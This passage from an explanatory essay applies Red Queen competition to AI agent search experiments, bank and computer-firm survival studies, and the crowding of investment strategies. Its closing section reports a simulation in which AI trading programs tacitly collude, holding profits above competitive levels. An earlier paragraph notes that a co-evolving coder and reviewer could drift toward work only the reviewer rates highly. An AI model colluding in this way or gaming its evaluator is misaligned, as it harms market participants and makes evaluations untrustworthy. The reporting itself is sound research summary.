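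The coding result doesn't prove that the reviewer's evolution caused the gain, because the reviewer also gave the search a source of information besides the software tests. A reviewer that never changed might have provided part of the gain. Of the edits the system accepted, 83% affected code that the coder and the reviewer shared, so work on one could also improve the other.

A robot experiment better isolates the effect of changing the task. Iacob and colleagues had agents design the rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot, then measured how well the same agents could design rewards for jumping, a task the search had never used. In one treatment, the search always scored the designs on ordinary walking. In the other, it placed a progressively larger obstacle in the robot's path. The changing task raised the average jumping score from 0.306 to 0.365, and all five of its searches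 produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of five for the fixed task. Each treatment had only five searches, but both used the same method. The change in task was also a helpful one, since getting over an obstacle is closer to jumping than ordinary walking is.

The standard that the code reviewer sets for the coder also moved in a helpful direction. The reviewer gains by agreeing more closely with the known verdicts, whereas a rival in Core War gains from any trick that makes the other program lose. A coder that adapts to the reviewer is therefore usually adapting to a better standard. Without the known verdicts, the coder and reviewer could drift together towards work that only the reviewer rates highly.

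The researchers made the relationship more adversarial when they applied the method to scientific papers. A reviewer from the search with fixed evaluation accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human ones. In the evolving system, whenever a new reviewer took over, later candidates earned credit for rejecting the AI-written papers its predecessor had accepted, even if those papers were good. This search found a reviewer that accepted human and AI papers at similar rates. It was right about 80% of the time on papers with known outcomes, somewhat less often than the lenient reviewer.

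Progress is much harder to measure when the work has no correct answer. Four AI reviewers accepted an average of 40.5% of papers from the evolving search's most successful writer, compared with 21.8% for the writer from the search with fixed evaluation. But individual reviewers' acceptance rates for the first writer ranged from 5% to 86%. A system that wrote mathematical proofs averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a hand-built system, when the panel included the grader that had evolved alongside it. Without that grader, the evolved system averaged 4.03 and the hand-built system 4.08.

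## Firms and investors whose advantages are copied

Researchers who ask whether competition improves firms have to work from records of when each firm entered a market, which rivals it faced there and when it left. They can't make a bank from 1950 compete against the banks of 1920, the way biologists can revive frozen bacteria and make them compete against their descendants.

In 1996 Barnett and Hansen applied Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis to firms. In their model, a firm that loses business to competitors searches for improvements until its results are acceptable again. Those improvements take business from its rivals, which start searching too. Eventually the rivals' improvements force the first firm to search again, and the cycle makes all of them stronger competitors.

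Barnett and Hansen tested the model on the failure rates of 2,970 retail banks that operated in Illinois between 1900 and 1993, according to *The Red Queen Effect*, Delacour and Liarte's (2012) review of this research. Recent experience of competition made a bank less likely to fail, but experience from the more distant past could make it more likely to fail. This is a competency trap, in which a firm keeps relying on skills that worked against rivals who have since changed or disappeared.

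Barnett and Hansen also concluded that facing many different generations of rivals was harmful, though Delacour and Liarte's summary table reverses this result. A bank's lessons from one set of rivals may conflict with what it needs to compete with the next, whereas phages became generalists when their hosts kept changing.

### Many rivals or many years

Barnett and Pontikes (2008), in *The Red Queen, Success Bias, and Organizational Inertia*, developed the model with data on 2,602 companies that made general-purpose computers in the United States. They separate the number of different rivals a firm has faced, K, from its total years of rivalry, T. A firm that has faced three rivals for four years each has K = 3 and T = 12. Its risk of failing is

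failure rate = baseline × e^(aK + bT)

Barnett and Pontikes expect a to be positive, because adapting to each new rival has a cost, and b to be negative, because a firm learns from each further year. With invented values of 0.003 for a and −0.001 for b, three firms would compare like this:

| Rivals faced (K) | Years against each | Total years of rivalry (T) | Failure rate compared with baseline |
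|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 1.22 times |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 0.82 times |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 2.72 times |

The last two firms have competed for equally long, but competition has made one less likely to fail and the other nearly three times as likely to fail. With these values, a firm has to face a rival for more than three years before the benefits of experience outweigh the drawbacks of adapting.

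Turnover among rivals therefore matters a great deal. The microcomputer market had an average of about 335 competitors a year. If none of them ever left, a firm would face the same 335 rivals throughout its first decade. If new firms replaced a tenth of them every year, it would face about 640 rivals in that decade, for little more than five years each. In fact, averaged over all firms and years, microcomputer makers had accumulated only about 660 years of rivalry against 330 different rivals, or two years for each.

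To separate recent from distant experience, Barnett and Pontikes divide the number of rivals a firm faced in each past year by the square root of how many years ago that was. The result counts as recent experience and the remainder as distant, so 100 rivals faced four years ago add 50 to each. Because every year before the most recent one adds to both measures, they are closely correlated, at 0.89 among microcomputer makers. Recent experience and the number of different rivals have a correlation of 0.98, which makes an estimate of either one's separate effect about five times less precise than if they were unrelated. The evidence that experience affects survival is therefore stronger than the evidence that recent, distant and varied experience have different effects.

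### Strong at home, weak next door

Barnett and Pontikes found that computer makers that had faced more competition in a market were more likely to survive there, but less likely to survive when they entered a new one. Among makers of midrange computers, which are smaller than mainframes, those with more of this experience were more likely to move into microcomputers, even though the experience made the move riskier.

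They attribute this to a success bias. Managers whose firm has survived years of competition may conclude that it is good at change in general, when it has only become good at one kind of business. The firm's improvements helped it survive in its original market and became a weakness only when the managers took it into a different market.

Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson describe two other explanations for why dominant firms do badly with new technology. A firm may invest too little in the new product for fear of losing sales of the old one, or its habits and ways of thinking may make it slow to notice and use the opportunity. Fear of losing sales doesn't explain why the more experienced midrange makers entered microcomputers more readily, though it could explain why they did badly afterwards if they invested too little.

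### Survivors, booms and buyouts

Competition can make the average firm stronger even if no firm improves. Suppose a market has 50 strong firms, each with a 5% chance of failing in any year, and 50 weak ones with a 30% chance. The average risk is 17.5%. After five years about 39 strong firms and eight weak ones remain, and the average risk has fallen to about 9.5%. A researcher who compared the survivors with new entrants might mistakenly conclude that the survivors had learned from competing.

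Barnett and Pontikes avoid the crudest form of this mistake because their data include the firms that failed. They also control for size, years in the market and whether a firm started in another industry. But two firms that match on all of these can still differ in quality. Distant experience harmed the banks, which is some evidence that weeding-out wasn't the only process at work, because weeding-out should generally leave survivors stronger. This evidence isn't conclusive, since rivals long ago may have eliminated firms with traits that would have been useful later.

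Red Queen theorists count the weeding-out of weaker firms, alongside learning, as one of the ways competition produces strong competitors. The difference between the two is crucial for a firm deciding whether to change itself. If an industry's firms are strong mainly because weaker ones were weeded out, their strength is no evidence that any of them gained by changing.

Growing demand can also bias the results, because it both attracts rivals and keeps firms alive. Barnett and Pontikes therefore control for national output, interest rates, computer shipments, and how many firms entered and left each year. These controls can't fix a flaw in their measure of failure, which counts a firm as having left the market if a considerably larger one buys it. The data therefore don't distinguish a firm that built a valuable product and sold at a high price from one that went bankrupt.

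### Why large firms may learn less

Delacour and Liarte also review research on disk drives, beer and telephone companies in which large firms gradually became weaker competitors than small ones. The proposed reason is that large firms can shield themselves from competition for a time, so they face less pressure to improve.

The disk-drive data cover 171 manufacturers between 1956 and 1998. For each year that a firm had competed, while small, against one domestic rival with a fully overlapping product range, its failure rate was about 1.2% lower. Ten such years would make it about 11% lower. Experience gained while a firm was large made no clear difference. Small firms with more experience also seemed more dangerous to their rivals, though that estimate was less certain. Large manufacturers nevertheless stayed ahead in technology for most of the period, so a firm can lead its industry in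 technology without becoming harder to compete with in other ways.

### A move and the replies to it

Derfus, Maggitti and colleagues (2008), in *The Red Queen effect*, followed more than 4,700 individual moves, such as price cuts, new products and expansions into new places. This let them measure what a firm gains from particular changes, which studies of failure over decades don't show. A firm's moves raised its own performance, but they also led rivals to make more moves, and faster, which then lowered the first firm's performance.

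The researchers found these moves by analysing almost 77,000 newspaper, journal and trade-magazine articles about 11 industries, according to the Smith School's *Research by Curt Grimm and Ken Smith*. They used only the earliest report of each move and counted the days until a rival reacted. They measured performance by profit relative to assets and to sales. This approach captures public moves well, but probably misses many unpublicised ones, such as a cheaper production process.

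A move helps a firm only if it adds more to the firm's performance than rivals' replies take away. If a price cut adds 3 points and each reply takes away 1, the firm still gains after two replies but loses after four. Even a losing move may be right if doing nothing would lose more. Curt Grimm and Ken Smith, two of the researchers, say that it is always better to act than not to. That goes further than their finding that managers should be more careful in slow-growing industries and in those that a few firms dominate, where each firm's results depend more on what its rivals do.

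Allowing for industry growth also helps separate the effect of a firm's moves from that of a boom in demand, when every firm may make more moves and more money. It doesn't rule out that profitable firms make more moves because they can afford to.

Other research also suggests that aggression benefits some firms but not others. In *Does It Pay to Compete Aggressively?*, Andrevski and Ferrier (2016) studied 141 firms in personal computers and two other highly competitive industries. They examined whether firms' own resources, and those they could reach through alliances, explained the difference. An aggressive firm is in a poor position if it can't fund another round of moves after its rivals respond to the first.

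The best response also seems to change as rivals become more alike. Queen's University summarizes research by Goudarzi, Ahmadi and Andrevski on US public companies from 2001 to 2022. When rivals moved moderately close to a firm's market position, the firm defended itself with more moves and more varied ones. When rivals came extremely close, escalation became counterproductive, and firms made fewer kinds of moves and began to depart from industry norms. These adjustments helped performance.

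### Copying the leader

A firm can succeed in copying a rival and still do worse as a result. Delacour and Liarte describe a study by Lampel and Shamsie of 425 films from 1990–91 and 2000–01, which found that studios compared themselves with one another and imitated each other's strategies even where this led to poorer results.

An industry may still benefit from copying. Fang and Denrell (2021), in *Competition Shifting Leadership and Industrial Progress*, argue that competition makes imitation more useful because it produces varied leaders who change over time. Rivals can learn more from five firms that lead in turn than from one that leads for 20 years, whose mistakes they may copy along with its strengths. Southwest Airlines put so much pressure on other US airlines that most of them came to resemble it. Grimm and Smith consider the industry more efficient as a result, though passengers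 may have gained more from this than the airlines did.

According to Delacour and Liarte, Beinhocker studied more than 400 companies over 30 years and found that firms rarely outperform their competitors for more than five years at a time. With advantages that short, a change would pay easily if it cost six months of the extra profit it brought, but barely if it cost four years' worth.

### Investment strategies that fill up

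Investors can often copy a strategy much faster than a firm can copy a factory, and their own trades use up the opportunity. Suppose several investors know that a share priced at $90 is really worth $100, and every million shares they order raises the price they all pay by $1. If each buys the amount that earns it the most, given what the others buy, they do this well:

| Investors | Shares each one buys | Price paid | Profit for each | Total profit |
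|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 million | $95.00 | $25 million | $25 million |
| 2 | 3.33 million | $96.67 | $11.1 million | $22.2 million |
| 10 | 0.91 million | $99.09 | $0.8 million | $8.3 million |

Two investors could earn $12.5 million each if they bought 2.5 million shares apiece. But either one could then gain by buying more, because the other would bear part of the resulting price increase. A tenth investor would still profit from joining, even though the ten together would earn a third of what one would have earned alone. As with the toxin-making bacteria, what benefits each individual reduces what the group gets.

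*How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction* (Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer, 2021) treats the money invested in each strategy like the size of an animal population. Its model market has value investors, who buy what looks cheap, trend followers, who buy what has been rising, and noise traders, whose trades are partly random. Each strategy's return depends strongly on how much money follows it and the other two. Without chance fluctuations, money would slowly move between the strategies until none had an advantage. With realistic fluctuations, the market spends long periods away from that point, because investors can't easily tell which strategy is better.

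The same arithmetic applies to real investors. If a strategy beats the alternative by an average of 5 percentage points a year, but the gap typically varies by 10 points from year to year, they need about 16 years of results to distinguish the advantage from luck with reasonable confidence. By then, other investors may have copied the strategy and eliminated its advantage.

The three strategies in the model compete, but near the balance point, more money in any one of them raises the returns of the other two, so they don't form a cycle. The model is deliberately simple, but real funds constantly combine and revise their strategies.

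### What happens after publication

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, measured how the returns of investment strategies change once others can read about them. They took 97 company characteristics that academic studies had found to predict stock returns. For each characteristic, they tracked a portfolio that bought the shares with the best predicted returns and bet against those with the worst. Returns were 26% lower between the end of the original study's data and its publication than during the period the study covered, and 58% lower after publication.

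Comparing the two periods helps address a selection problem much like that of the surviving firms. Journals tend to publish striking results, and some of those are due to luck. The effect of luck disappears as soon as the original data end, whether or not anybody has read the study. McLean and Pontiff therefore treat the initial 26% drop as the most that luck could explain, and attribute the further drop of 32 percentage points to investors who learned of the strategy from the publication.

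Other patterns support that explanation. Strategies with higher original returns lost more, as one would expect if they attracted more money. Those that relied on risky, hard-to-trade shares kept higher returns, probably because copying them is more expensive. After publication, a strategy's returns began to move more closely with those of other published strategies, which suggests that the same investors were using several of them.

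A strategy that earned 10% a year in the original data would earn 7.4% before publication and 4.2% afterwards, a 58% decline from the original return. If trading it cost 5% a year, an investor who used it from the start would have made money until publication, while a reader who copied it from the journal would lose 0.8% a year. Finding the strategy early would still have been worthwhile, unless finding it cost more than those first years brought in.

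### Trading programs that hold back

Trading programs that learn by themselves may make opportunities last longer, although they could be expected to use them up even faster. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which several programs had useful information about an asset and learned from experience how heavily to trade on it. The programs kept their profits above the competitive level without communicating or being told to cooperate.

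This happened in two ways. In some conditions, the programs learned to answer signs of aggressive trading with aggressive trading of their own, which made holding back worthwhile. In others, they shared a flaw in how they learned. They stopped trading aggressively after a few bad results that might have been bad luck, so they never learned that it was profitable. A better learner could profit at the expense of programs with this flaw, but programs of the first kind would respond by trading aggressively too.
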